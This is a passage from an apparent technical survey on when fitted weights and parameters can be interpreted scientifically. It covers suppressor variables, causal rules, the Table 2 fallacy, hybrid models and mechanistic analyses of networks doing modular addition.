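The results are a good reason not to dismiss every weight map, but they come from one patient and two methods. They were most reassuring when many electrodes carried the signal, which also leaves fewer electrodes that could be false positives. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda say that in real recordings of this kind, typically only 2% to 20% of electrodes respond to a given condition. A strong signal also doesn't help with every method. In the example where x₂ gets twice the weight of x₁, doubling the difference between the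 conditions doubles both weights and leaves their ratio unchanged. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda accept that it is hard to tell which situation a given data set is in.

### The most accurate decoder and the most truthful map

Kia, Vega Pons and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability of Multivariate Brain Maps in Linear Brain Decoding*, asked whether researchers should choose a decoder by its accuracy if they want to interpret its weights. They measured interpretability as the cosine of the angle between the decoder's weights and the true map, averaged over many resampled training sets. A value of 1 means that the weights always point in the same direction as the true map.

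Kia and colleagues applied the lasso to the example in which x₂ gets twice the weight of x₁. The most accurate decoder was right 98.8% of the time but scored only 0.45 for interpretability. A much heavier penalty removed x₂, which raised interpretability to 1 and lowered accuracy to 92.9%. Haufe and colleagues had argued that penalties do not make weights interpretable. Kia and colleagues reply that penalties can, if the researcher does not choose them for accuracy alone. In this example, however, the Haufe transformation gives the correct map without reducing accuracy.

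Kia and colleagues then used magnetic recordings from 16 people looking at pictures of faces and scrambled faces. The true map for such data is unknown, so they substituted the difference between the average recordings in the two conditions. Choosing the penalty to maximize accuracy gave an average accuracy of 83% and an interpretability of 0.31. Choosing it to maximize a combination of accuracy and interpretability gave 79% and 0.62. When they used the difference map itself as the decoder's weights, the accuracy was only 58%.

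This is clear evidence that accuracy and agreement with the difference map can conflict. It is weaker evidence for the new selection method, which was bound to do well on a measure it was designed to increase. Kia and colleagues also prove that the difference map is proportional to the Haufe pattern of a least-squares decoder, so their results do not show that choosing a better penalty can replace the transformation. Their main practical argument is that the covariance matrix is hard to estimate with few trials and tens of thousands of measurements.

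### Causes and effects in encoding and decoding models

Even an accurate map of where a signal appears does not show what causes what. *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) sets out which causal conclusions each kind of model supports, including nonlinear models. In this paper, a feature of brain activity is relevant for encoding if it is statistically related to the experimental condition, and relevant for decoding if it still helps to predict the condition when all the other measured features are known.

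The conclusions also depend on whether the experimental condition is a stimulus or a response. Researchers can assign a stimulus, such as a sound, at random, so any related brain activity must be an effect of it. Earlier brain activity may cause a response, such as a hand movement, but an unmeasured factor may also cause both.

| Relevant for encoding? | Relevant for decoding? | Condition is a stimulus | Condition is a response |
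|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Effect, direct or indirect | Possible cause |
| Yes | No | Indirect effect | Not a direct cause |
| No | Yes | Not an effect, but gives context | Not a cause, but gives context |
| No | No | Neither an effect nor context | Neither a cause nor context |

Decoding alone is inconclusive in both kinds of experiment. Suppose a sound activates region A, which activates region B. B's activity is an effect of the sound, but it adds nothing to decoding because A already contains all of B's information about the sound. Suppose instead that the sound and region B both influence region A. B's activity then helps decode the sound because it explains some of the variation in A, even though the sound has no effect on B. In this case B is a suppressor, like the electrode that records only the heartbeat. Weichwald and colleagues prefer to say that B provides context, because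 its role in decoding shows that it influences another feature or shares a cause with one.

They applied the rules to recordings from 18 people who saw on-screen instructions either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. The results suggested that the instruction directly affected rhythms over the areas for movement, vision or both, meaning that the effect did not pass through another measured feature. Areas such as the anterior cingulate cortex seemed to respond only through other parts of the brain. The conclusion about indirect effects also depends on not having found relevance for decoding, which could be due to too little data.

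The Haufe transformation makes these rules easier to use because it derives an encoding model from a linear decoder. But a zero in the resulting pattern only means that two variables are uncorrelated. Weichwald and colleagues point out that zero correlation implies independence if all the variables are jointly normally distributed, but not in general.

The rules also assume that causal influences never cancel out exactly. *Simpson's Paradox is suppression, but Lord's Paradox is neither* discusses an example in which they do. Half of the treated patients died, and so did half of the untreated ones. Women had a higher death rate than men (56% compared with 40%) and were more likely to receive the treatment. Within each sex, treated patients died less often than untreated ones. A regression that includes sex therefore gives the treatment a nonzero coefficient even though treatment and death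 are uncorrelated, and here the coefficient may describe a real benefit.

### The Table 2 fallacy

Adjusting for a variable such as sex can make the coefficient of a treatment more trustworthy, but it does not justify interpreting the coefficient for sex in the same way. In medical papers, Table 1 often describes the participants and Table 2 lists all the coefficients from one regression. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named the error of interpreting all these coefficients in the same way.

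Their main example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of a stroke. Smoking and age may affect both, so the regression includes all three variables. Suppose smoking raises the risk of a stroke by 2 percentage points directly. It also raises the chance of HIV infection by 10 points, and HIV raises the risk of a stroke by 5. The total effect of smoking is then

2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.5 percentage points.

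A regression on the risk itself gives HIV a coefficient of 5, which is its total effect. It gives smoking a coefficient of 2, which leaves out the part of smoking's effect that passes through HIV, because the regression compares smokers and non-smokers with the same HIV status. Both numbers are correct, but a reader who compares them as total effects will underestimate the harm from smoking. The coefficient for age also leaves out any effect of age through smoking or HIV.

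The coefficients may also differ in how biased they are. Suppose a stressful job, which nobody recorded, makes people more likely to smoke and to have a stroke but affects HIV infection only through smoking. The HIV coefficient is still correct, because adjusting for smoking blocks the link between HIV and stress. The smoking coefficient is too high because it includes some of the harm from stress. The age coefficient is biased too, even if age and stress are unrelated in the population. If people tend to smoke either because they are older or because they have stressful jobs, a young smoker is more likely than an old one to have a stressful job. Comparing smokers of different ages therefore makes ageing look less harmful than it is.

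Statisticians call smoking a collider here because age and stress both influence it. Adjusting for a collider creates an association between its causes, and *cc-Shapley* (2026) also attributes suppression to this effect. In the electrode example, x₁ is a collider because the brain signal and the heartbeat both influence it. For a given x₁, a higher heartbeat reading means a lower brain signal, so x₂ has a negative weight.

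*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains why a single regression cannot fix the problem. The regression adjusts each coefficient for all the other variables in the model, but a variable that confounds one effect may mediate another. Westreich and Greenland suggest reporting only the coefficient for the main exposure, or fitting a separate model for each total effect. In their example, a researcher would leave out HIV to estimate the total effect of smoking, and leave out both HIV and smoking to estimate the total effect of age.

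Researchers disagree about whether the other coefficients are worth publishing. *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data* advises against publishing them because they have no substantive causal meaning. Westreich and Greenland are less strict. They note that the direct effect of smoking, for instance, can help other researchers estimate the bias in studies that did not measure smoking. A coefficient can be useful in this way if the paper states what kind of effect it estimates and what assumptions the estimate requires.

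### Explanations of nonlinear models

Suppressors also affect methods for explaining more complex models, many of which score the importance of each input. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, calculated what several of these methods do with a simple classifier. Only x₁ is related to the class, but the noise in x₁ and x₂ is correlated. The best weights satisfy

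w₂/w₁ = −c s₁/s₂,

where c is the correlation and s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the noise. With a correlation of 0.8 and noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5, the weights have almost the same size. A method that scores inputs by the gradient, meaning how fast the output changes with each input, therefore rates x₁ and x₂ as equally important. Scrambling the values of one input at a time, as Breiman did with the hepatitis data, gives x₂ about a quarter of the score of x₁. The Haufe pattern gives it zero.

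These scores describe the model correctly, because the classifier does use x₂. Wilming and colleagues count them as errors because their definition of importance, which they call tentative, requires an input to be statistically associated with the target. The scores become misleading when someone uses them to learn about the world. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) notes that changing a suppressor may have no effect on the real outcome, even if it changes the model's prediction. An expert might also reject a good model because it relies on an input that seems irrelevant.

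The scores also do not distinguish a suppressor from a misleading shortcut, because both can score highly. If photographs of horses often have a watermark, a network may use the watermark as a shortcut to recognise horses. *Feature salience* (2026) describes a watermark that acts as a suppressor. It is unrelated to the class but covers part of the object, so the best model uses it to work out what lies underneath.

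Checking each input for an association with the target does not always help. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, give an example with two independent signals, s₁ and s₂, and interference d:

x₁ = s₁ + d
x₂ = s₂ − d
x₃ = d.

The class depends on whether s₁ and s₂ have the same sign. The best classifier calculates (x₁ − x₃)(x₂ + x₃), which equals s₁s₂, and checks whether the result is positive. None of the three inputs is associated with the class on its own, including the two that contain the signals.

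For a case with s₁ = 2 and s₂ = −1, the gradient of this product is −1 for x₁, 2 for x₂ and 3 for x₃, so x₃, which contains only interference, gets the highest score. Gjølbye and colleagues' method, PatternLocal, first approximates the model linearly around the case, here with weights −1, 2 and 3. It then applies the Haufe transformation using data from the same neighbourhood. The covariance of x₃ with the weighted sum is proportional to −1 − 2 + 3, so x₃ gets a score of zero.

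This result requires a neighbourhood large enough to preserve the correlations between the inputs. In a very small neighbourhood, the inputs are almost uncorrelated, and the pattern becomes nearly proportional to the original weights. The method also needs training data that are representative and roughly aligned, such as medical scans taken from the same angle.

Gjølbye and colleagues tested PatternLocal on small networks that classified images of simple geometric shapes in noise. In some images they smoothed the noise, so that background pixels became correlated with pixels in the shape and could act as suppressors. PatternLocal usually located the shapes better than ten alternatives. However, when the shapes could move and rotate and the noise was smooth, simple edge-detection filters did as well or better. These filters do not use the network, so a good score on this test does not by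 itself show that a method explains what the network does. The researchers also tuned the methods by comparing their explanations with the known locations of the shapes, which is impossible when nobody knows which pixels matter.

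## Parameters that stand for scientific quantities

Scientists often decide what a parameter will mean before they fit it. A psychologist writes an equation for how people learn from rewards, with a parameter for a person's learning rate. A transport economist's model includes the value that travellers put on their time, and an ecologist's includes the sensitivity of an ecosystem to temperature. Each parameter is meant to represent a quantity that exists outside the fitting procedure, but its fitted value may not measure that quantity.

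The learning rate comes from reinforcement-learning models, which describe how someone chooses between options that sometimes pay a reward. Suppose a person expects an option to pay V and then receives r. The model says that the expectation changes to

V ← V + α(r − V),

where α is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1. If α is 0.3 and V starts at 0, two rewards of 1 raise V to 0.3 and then to 0.51, and a reward of 0 lowers it to 0.357. A second equation turns expectations into choices. The probability of choosing option A over option B is

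1/(1 + e^(−(V_A − V_B)/τ)),

where τ is the decision noise. When A's expected reward is higher by 0.3, the person chooses A 95% of the time if τ is 0.1, but only 57% of the time if τ is 1. Researchers see only the choices and rewards, and have to infer α and τ from them.

### Parameter recovery

Before interpreting the fitted values, researchers can check whether their procedure is able to find the right ones. This check is called parameter recovery and has four steps:

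1. Choose known parameter values that cover the range expected in real people.
2. Simulate choices from the model with these values, using as many trials as the real experiment.
3. Fit the model to the simulated choices in exactly the same way as to the real ones.
4. Compare the fitted values with the known ones.

Recovery fails if the fitted values scatter widely around the known ones or are consistently too high or too low. Two parameters can also compensate for each other. For instance, after a single reward of 1 from option A, V_A is α and V_B is still 0, so the next choice depends only on α/τ. Only later choices can distinguish a learner with high α and high τ from one with low α and low τ if the ratio is the same.

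If recovery succeeds, the experiment has enough data to determine the parameters, provided that people learn as the model describes. Recovery is no evidence that they do, because the simulated people are programmed to follow the model.

Suppose a person's expectation is the average of all the rewards so far. The learning equation can describe this, but only with a learning rate of 1/n on trial n. This rate averages 0.29 over the first ten trials and 0.05 over the first 100. A researcher who assumes a constant rate will tend to get a lower value from a longer experiment, and may conclude that its participants learned more slowly. Parameter recovery would not reveal the mistake, because the researcher would simulate only people with a constant learning rate.

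Nassar and Gold (2013), in *A Healthy Fear of the Unknown*, demonstrated this problem by fitting common reinforcement-learning models to simulated data. Models that left out a factor that had influenced the simulated choices could still pass many standard tests of fit, but their estimates of the remaining parameters were biased. Researchers can look for such biases by simulating data from a richer model and fitting the simpler one to them, as White and colleagues did with growth factors. But this only works for factors someone has thought of, and Nassar and Gold consider the unknown ones the most harmful.

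### The same people in three tasks

If a learning rate is a lasting characteristic of a person, different experiments should give similar values for the same person. In *The interpretation of computational model parameters depends on the context*, Eckstein, Master and colleagues (2022) tested this with 291 people aged 8 to 30, who each completed three learning tasks in one session.

In the butterfly task, participants learned which of two flowers each of four butterflies preferred. Choosing the preferred flower was rewarded 70% of the time, and choosing the other was rewarded 30% of the time. In the box task, one of two boxes contained a gold coin 75% of the time and the other was always empty, but the boxes switched roles without warning. In the memory task, participants learned which of three buttons went with each of two to five pictures, and correct answers always earned a reward.

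Eckstein and colleagues compared many models for each task and chose the best. Some of these models had separate learning rates for rewards and disappointments, and some had a parameter for forgetting. The table gives the average fitted values and shows whether a person's value in one task helped predict their value in another after adjusting for age.

| Parameter | Butterflies | Boxes | Memory | Did it carry over? |
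|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate after a reward | 0.22 | 0.77 | 0.07 | Weakly between butterflies and each other task, but not between boxes and memory |
| Learning rate after no reward | Fixed at 0 | 0.62 | 0.03 | No |
| Decision noise | 0.095 | 0.33 | On a different scale | Weakly between butterflies and each other task, but not between boxes and memory |
| Forgetting | 0.056 | Not in the model | 0.19 | No |

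The average parameter values differed more between tasks than between people doing the same task. Even when people's values for a parameter were related across tasks, the relationship was weak. It was strongest for decision noise, where people one standard deviation above average in the butterfly task were typically 0.28 standard deviations above average in the box task.

In the box task, the learning rate after no reward fell during childhood and reached its lowest point at around 13 to 15, whereas in the memory task it rose into early adulthood. Eckstein and colleagues think this reflects what the tasks required. An empty box could be bad luck, so it was often best to ignore it. In the memory task, a missing reward always meant the answer was wrong, so it was best to learn from it immediately. Older participants may have adapted better to both tasks.

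Weak relationships could also result from noisy estimates. To check this, the researchers simulated people who had the same parameters in all three tasks and analysed the simulated data in the same way. Every parameter then generalised across the tasks. The correlations among real people were significantly lower for most parameters and pairs of tasks, so noise alone does not explain the result.

This comparison has the same limitation as parameter recovery, because the simulated people followed the models exactly. The real participants probably also used their working memory. The memory-task model represents working memory separately, but the butterfly-task model does not, and the learning rate in the butterfly task was related to the working-memory parameters in the memory task. Some of the difference between 0.22 and 0.07 may therefore come from the models. A better model might still identify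 something stable in each person, but these results are no reason to think that the usual learning rate is stable.

Eckstein and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot measure a person's "intrinsic learning rate". Some earlier studies found that learning rates rise with age, while others found that they fall or peak in adolescence. These findings need not contradict one another if the tasks differed. Likewise, a study that finds lower learning rates in patients than in healthy people supports a claim about how the patients learn in that task, but does not show that they learn slowly in general.

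The parameters did describe behaviour consistently. In both the butterfly and box tasks, people with a higher learning rate after rewards were more likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded. A learning rate can therefore be a good summary of what someone did, even if it is a poor measure of a trait.

### Signs and sizes in choice models

Economists who study travel use models in which each option has a utility, a number for how attractive it is. A simple version is

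utility = −0.1 × minutes − 0.5 × euros.

A train that takes 30 minutes and costs €6 has a utility of −6, while a bus that takes 50 minutes and costs €3 has −6.5. With the choice equation from the learning model and τ set to 1, 62% of travellers take the train. The ratio of the time coefficient to the cost coefficient gives the value of time, 0.1/0.5 = 0.2 euros per minute, so travellers would pay €12 to save an hour.

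Choice modellers check a model of travel choices by looking at the signs and sizes of its coefficients. The coefficients on time and cost should both be negative, because people usually prefer quick and cheap journeys. If the cost coefficient were positive, the model would most likely have left something out, such as the comfort of expensive trains. Coefficients that implied travellers value their time at €500 an hour would also be suspicious, even if the model predicted well.

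This check is possible because the equation comes from a theory of how people choose. *Choice modelling in the age of machine learning* (van Cranenburgh, Wang and colleagues, 2021) contrasts such models, whose parameters get their meaning from the theory, with ordinary machine learning. An analyst who trains a neural network makes few assumptions about how people choose, so has no reason to expect any particular weight to be positive or negative. The weight from cost to a hidden unit could have either sign, depending on the unit's output weight. The analyst can still check the network's behaviour, for example by raising the fare and seeing whether the predicted share of passengers falls.

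A coefficient can also pass the check and be wrong. Suppose leaving out comfort changes the coefficient on cost from −0.5 to −0.25. The sign is still correct, and the value of time doubles to €24 an hour, which is also believable. Van Cranenburgh and colleagues point out that the parameters are meaningful only if the model and its theory are correct, and they describe the choice of a final model as often ad hoc and subjective. If analysts keep changing a model until its coefficients look reasonable, those coefficients are no longer independent evidence for the model.

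### Neural networks inside physical equations

Hybrid models combine a scientific equation with a neural network, which supplies the parts that scientists do not know how to write down. For example, ecologists often model the carbon dioxide that an ecosystem's organisms release as

R = R_b × Q₁₀^((T − 15)/10),

where T is the air temperature in degrees Celsius and R_b is the base respiration, the rate at 15 degrees. Q₁₀ is the factor by which respiration increases when the temperature rises by 10 degrees. Base respiration depends on the season and other conditions in complicated ways, so a neural network calculates it. Training adjusts Q₁₀ and the network's weights together.

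The network can make Q₁₀ impossible to determine. Suppose the true Q₁₀ is 1.5 and the base respiration is always 2. Respiration is then 1.33 at 5 degrees, 2 at 15 degrees and 3 at 25 degrees. If the model instead has a Q₁₀ of 2, the network can compensate with a base respiration of 2.67 at 5 degrees, 2 at 15 degrees and 1.5 at 25 degrees. The predictions are identical, and the network can compensate in the same way for any positive Q₁₀. Earth scientists call this kind of ambiguity equifinality.

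Cohrs, Varando and colleagues (2024), in *Causal hybrid modeling with double machine learning*, estimated Q₁₀ from simulated data with a true value of 1.5. When the network received temperature as an input, the average estimate was between 2.1 and 2.3, and more data hardly narrowed the spread. The estimates covered a limited range because of the starting value and the biases of the training method, but that range could be mistaken for real information about Q₁₀. Without temperature as an input to the network, the estimates approached 1.5 as the data increased.

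This ambiguity matters because scientists often choose hybrid models for the quantities inside them. In *To bucket or not to bucket?*, Acuña Espinoza, Loritz and colleagues (2024) studied hydrological models in which a neural network continually adjusts the parameters of a simpler model. These hybrids predicted no better than purely data-driven models. According to the paper, their remaining advantage is that they give access to variables they were not trained to predict. But a good fit to the training variable is weak evidence that those other variables are right.

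*Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (Gikalo, Reimers and colleagues, 2026) measured how wrong such parameters could be in a hybrid model of the world's water and carbon cycles. Water reaches the air by evaporating from soil and wet leaves and by transpiration, in which plants release it through their pores. The training data include the total but not the amount from each source. The transpiration share matters for predicting how plants respond to drought.

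The researchers trained ten models that differed only in their random seeds, and the spread in the transpiration share was 0.031, or about three percentage points. They then trained ten more with an added objective that pushed the models' average transpiration apart. Before each step, the method removed the part of this push that would, to a first approximation, have changed the fit to the data. The spread rose to 0.491, yet every model had a lower test loss than the worst of the original ten, and the typical test loss fell slightly. The small spread across seeds therefore did not show that the data determine the transpiration share well.

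Retraining a model with different seeds can therefore greatly understate how much a hidden quantity could vary. The experiment covers only one model and one quantity. Within that model, the true range may be even wider, because the method only pushes each model away from its nearest neighbours. Some of the shares may be unrealistic for other reasons, but the training data do not rule them out.

### Ways to keep the parameter in place

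The simplest remedy is to limit the network's inputs. If base respiration does not depend on the current temperature, the network does not need temperature as an input, and without it the network cannot reproduce the effect of Q₁₀ so easily. A good fit cannot confirm that base respiration is independent of the current temperature, which is a scientific assumption.

Even with this assumption, methods that prevent overfitting can distort Q₁₀. Cohrs and colleagues found that dropout made the ordinary hybrid substantially overestimate it when data were scarce. They avoided this with double machine learning, which estimates the parameter separately. Taking logarithms turns the respiration equation into

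log R = log R_b + ((T − 15)/10) × log Q₁₀.

One model predicts log R from the season, and another predicts the temperature term from the season. The researchers subtract each prediction from the actual value, then find the slope of the log R residuals against the temperature residuals. For example, if respiration is 22% higher than usual for the season on nights that are 5 degrees warmer than usual, Q₁₀ is 1.22², or about 1.5. Errors in the two seasonal models have little effect on this slope, because the method uses only the variation that the models leave unexplained.

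With real measurements from Neustift in Austria, double machine learning gave a Q₁₀ of about 1.41, which agrees with an earlier estimate of 1.41 ± 0.1. The ordinary hybrid gave about 1.3 without temperature as an input to the network and 2.8 with it. The agreement is encouraging, but the double machine learning estimate still depends on having measured everything that affects both temperature and respiration.

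Another approach is to restrict what the network can learn. In *Scientifically-Interpretable Reasoning Network (ScIReN)*, Fan, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a simulation of carbon moving between 140 pools in the soil. They generated artificial data in which four hidden parameters, such as the rates of these movements, depended on local conditions in known ways. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than always predicting the average.

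An ordinary hybrid model predicted soil carbon with an R² of 0.996, but its R² for the hidden parameters was only 0.226 and varied widely between runs. It used a smooth S-shaped function to keep the parameters within plausible limits. Replacing this with a function made of straight lines raised the R² for the hidden parameters to 0.721, while the R² for soil carbon was 0.995. ScIReN also replaces the network with a sum of separate curves, one for each input, and penalises unnecessary inputs and unnecessary bends in the curves. Its R² was 0.999 for soil carbon and 0.989 for the hidden parameters.

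These data suited ScIReN because only eight of the 40 possible relationships between inputs and parameters existed, and each was a simple curve. With real soil data, ScIReN and the ordinary hybrids fitted about equally well (R² of 0.57 to 0.59). Nobody knows the true parameters for the real soil, so this result cannot show whether ScIReN found them.

Fan and colleagues also made the problem easier by estimating only the four most influential parameters and fixing the other 17 at standard values. *Constrained hybrid modelling to predict microbial dynamics and organic matter turnover* (2026) describes a similar hybrid model that estimates a single influential parameter under additional constraints. Fixing parameters removes some of the ambiguity, but if a standard value is wrong, the estimated parameters may shift to compensate.

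Takeishi (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Hybrid Model Learning for Architecture-Agnostic Parameter Estimation*, looked for a remedy that works for any hybrid model. The idea is that a network can compensate for a wrong scientific parameter only if its weights are finely tuned, so the method favours networks that still predict well after small changes to their weights. At each training step, it shifts the weights slightly in the direction that makes the predictions worse, calculates the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights.

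Takeishi applied the method to measurements of air pressure in a wind tunnel. The learned scientific parameter differed from its accepted value by 0.696 with ordinary training and by 0.019 with the best version of the new method. The prediction error fell only from 53.1 to 50.9, so it was little indication that the original parameter was wrong. Penalising the size of the network's weights did not help, but penalising the network's departure from the scientific model reduced the parameter error to 0.044.

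The method that best estimates a parameter can make worse predictions than other methods. In a test with a simulated pendulum, a penalty on the network's output reduced the error in the estimated frequency from 0.020 to 0.0004 but raised the prediction error from 0.09 to 0.43. An analyst who chose the method with the lowest prediction error would have rejected the most accurate estimate of the frequency.

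Takeishi notes that none of these methods necessarily finds the correct value without specific assumptions about the data-generating process. For example, suppose that a scientific law contributes 2x to an outcome and an unknown process contributes x². The hybrid model is θx plus a network, with a small penalty on the square of the network's output. If x is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the penalty is smallest when θ is 2.75, because a steeper line fits part of the x² term. If x is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the penalty is smallest when θ is 2, the correct value. The penalty gives a single value of θ in both cases, but whether that value is correct depends on the range of the data.

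### Parametric matrix models

Instead of adding a network to an equation, researchers can make the equation itself trainable. Cook, Jammooa and colleagues (2024), in *Parametric Matrix Models*, do this for equations that use matrices, which are common in quantum physics. The possible energies of a quantum system are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the Hamiltonian. In many problems it has the form

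H(c) = H₀ + cH₁,

where c is a physical quantity such as the strength of a force between particles. The true matrices can be too large to work with. A parametric matrix model has the same form but uses much smaller matrices, and training adjusts their entries until the eigenvalues match known energies.

A small example is the matrix with rows (c, g) and (g, −c), where g is the only trainable number. Its eigenvalues are

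±√(c² + g²).

If g is 0.1, the gap between the two energies narrows to 0.2 at c = 0 and then widens again. A physicist could predict this from a measurement far from 0, because an energy of 1.005 at c = 1 is enough to calculate the size of g. A ReLU network trained only on values of c far from 0 would have no such equation to extrapolate with.

Cook and colleagues tested this kind of extrapolation on a model of 1,000 quantum particles whose lowest-energy state changes character abruptly at a certain interaction strength. They trained a machine-learning model with nine-by-nine matrices only on data away from the change. It reproduced the change accurately and did much better than a neural network with two hidden layers of 100 units. The matrix model had the same form as the true equations, and its loss included a term that allowed for an abrupt change, so some of its advantage came from what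 the researchers already knew.

The individual entries still have no fixed meaning. Rotating the small matrix by 45 degrees gives a matrix with rows (g, −c) and (−c, −g), which has the same eigenvalues but has g instead of c as its top left entry. Larger matrices have many more equivalent versions, and Cook and colleagues switch between them at random to speed up training. A physicist should therefore interpret the energies or the smallest gap between them, which are the same in every version.

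The meaning of these quantities also depends on where the training data came from. Cook uses parametric matrix models mainly as emulators, which are fast substitutes for simulations that can take hours or days to run. An emulator learns from the simulation's output, so it will usually reproduce any error in the simulation's physics.

The matrix form has no physical meaning by itself. Cook and colleagues proved that these models can approximate a very wide range of functions, and they trained one with 4,990 parameters to recognise handwritten digits with 97.4% accuracy. The eigenvalues and eigenvectors of its matrices are not the energies and states of a physical system, because the images of digits do not describe a system with a Hamiltonian.

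## Algorithms read directly from network weights

A neural network's weights determine how it computes its output from its input, even though most of them do not stand for anything in the process that generated the data. Researchers have worked out this computation in detail for some small networks. The best-known example is modular addition, where the answer is the remainder after dividing a + b by a fixed number p. Hours on a clock work this way with p = 12, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

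### Adding on a circle

*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023) studies a small transformer that adds two numbers, a and b, modulo p = 113. Transformers are the type of network behind most language models. Each number is given to the network as one of 113 unrelated symbols, so nothing in the input shows that 4 comes after 3. An embedding matrix turns each symbol into a list of 128 numbers. An attention layer combines the lists for a and b in proportions that can depend on the input, and 512 ReLU units process the result. The last weights turn the units' activations into 113 scores, one for each possible answer c, and the network picks the highest-scoring answer.

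Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network places the numbers on a circle and adds them by rotation. Choose a whole number k, called the frequency, and let A = 2πka/p, B = 2πkb/p and C = 2πkc/p. The algorithm then has three steps:

1. The embedding represents a by cos A and sin A, and b by cos B and sin B.
2. The middle of the network computes cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B and sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B.
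3. The last weights give each answer c the score cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C, which equals cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p).

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct remainder. The network doesn't need to subtract p, because adding a full turn to the angle doesn't change its cosine.

For example, take p = 7, k = 1, a = 3 and b = 5. The sum is 8, so the correct answer is 1. The embedding gives (−0.901, 0.434) for a and (−0.223, −0.975) for b. Step 2 gives

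cos(A + B) = 0.200 + 0.423 = 0.623
sin(A + B) = −0.097 + 0.878 = 0.782.

For c = 1, cos C and sin C are also 0.623 and 0.782, so the score is 0.623² + 0.782² = 1. The answers 0 and 2 score 0.623, and the others score below zero.

With p = 113 and only the frequency k = 1, the correct answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998, so a tiny error could change the prediction. The network avoids this by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five had equal weight, the correct answer would score 5 and its neighbours about −2.

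### Evidence from weights and from ablations

Some of the evidence for this algorithm comes from the weights alone. Nanda and colleagues wrote the embedding matrix as a sum of waves of different frequencies. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had an appreciable size, and later parts of the network made significant use of only five. The weights from the hidden units to the scores contained the same five frequencies. A cosine and a sine at each of these frequencies reproduced the weights with an error of less than 0.55% of their overall size.

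This supports the first and last steps, but for the middle step the researchers also had to run the network and examine its activations. For k = 14, the combination of activations that feeds the cosine was mainly

44.6 cos A cos B − 43.6 sin A sin B.

The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal in size, and they nearly are. A single multiple of cos(A + B) explained 93.2% of the variance in this combination, and the other nine combinations fitted at least as well.

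Ablations then showed that the network depends on these waves. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Removing all the others at once lowered the loss by 70%. When the researchers removed the ten cosine and sine directions from the hidden activations, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, above the 4.73 that results from giving every answer the same probability. These ablations are strong evidence that the network uses the five frequencies, but weaker evidence about how the hidden units come to carry the waves.

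The algorithm also formed before it visibly affected accuracy on pairs held out of training. Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. The network soon got every training pair right but did poorly on the held-out pairs. Held-out accuracy rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the training data, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking.

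To see what happened in between, the researchers removed the five frequencies at different stages of training and measured the loss on the training pairs. This loss rose from pass 1,400 to pass 9,400 while the ordinary held-out loss stayed flat, so the network was increasingly relying on the waves even for pairs it had already memorised. Over the next few thousand passes, weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights, removed the remaining memorised answers, and held-out accuracy jumped. As in the simulated gravity task, the network could contain the right mechanism and still predict poorly.

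According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), the random starting weights determine which frequencies a network adopts, so a claim about k = 14 applies to one trained network, while the trigonometric method can appear in many. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found this method in a network that receives pictures of a and b and generates a picture of the answer. The attention layer supplies the separate sines and cosines, and the next layer contains their products.

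### Clock and pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) argued that similar networks can use a different middle step. They called the algorithm described above the "clock". The clock multiplies quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b, which an attention layer can do because its proportions vary with the input. When they fixed the proportions, the network still learned to add, but apparently by another method, which they called the "pizza".

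The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points on the circle. The midpoint is

cos((A − B)/2) × (cos((A + B)/2), sin((A + B)/2)).

It lies in the direction (A + B)/2 or the opposite direction, so doubling its angle gives A + B in either case. ReLU units can do this approximately, because they can compute absolute values and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t. The resulting score is

|cos((A − B)/2)| × cos(A + B − C).

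The extra factor makes some sums harder than others. With p = 7 and k = 1, the pairs 4 + 4, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 all equal 1 modulo 7. The clock gives this answer a score of 1 each time, but the pizza gives it 1, 0.62 and 0.22. When two numbers are almost opposite each other on the circle, their midpoint is close to the centre, where its direction is hard to determine.

Zhong and colleagues tested this with p = 59 by reducing the embedding to a single circle. In the network with fixed attention, the pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in the scores, compared with 75% for the clock formula. That network's accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between a and b, while the accuracy of a network with ordinary attention did not depend on the difference. Using several circles compensates for the pizza algorithm's weakness, because a pair that is nearly opposite on one circle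 is usually not opposite on another. The fixed-attention network was right 32.8% of the time with one circle and 91.4% with three.

They also defined distance irrelevance as the typical spread of the correct answer's score among pairs with the same difference, divided by the spread among all pairs. It was 0.17 for the fixed-attention network and 0.85 for the ordinary one. When they gradually varied the strength of attention, networks changed from pizza to clock, with some apparently in between.

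Neither algorithm covers every network. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers in circles, and 12% or fewer of the deeper ones did. The researchers left the other networks largely unexplained. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) points out that they established the pizza algorithm's angle-doubling step by listing the hidden layer's outputs for all inputs. That paper explains the step as numerical integration. If many hidden units compute ReLU(cos(t − φ)) for evenly spaced values of φ, and each has an output weight proportional to cos 2φ, their weighted sum approximates an integral proportional to cos 2t.

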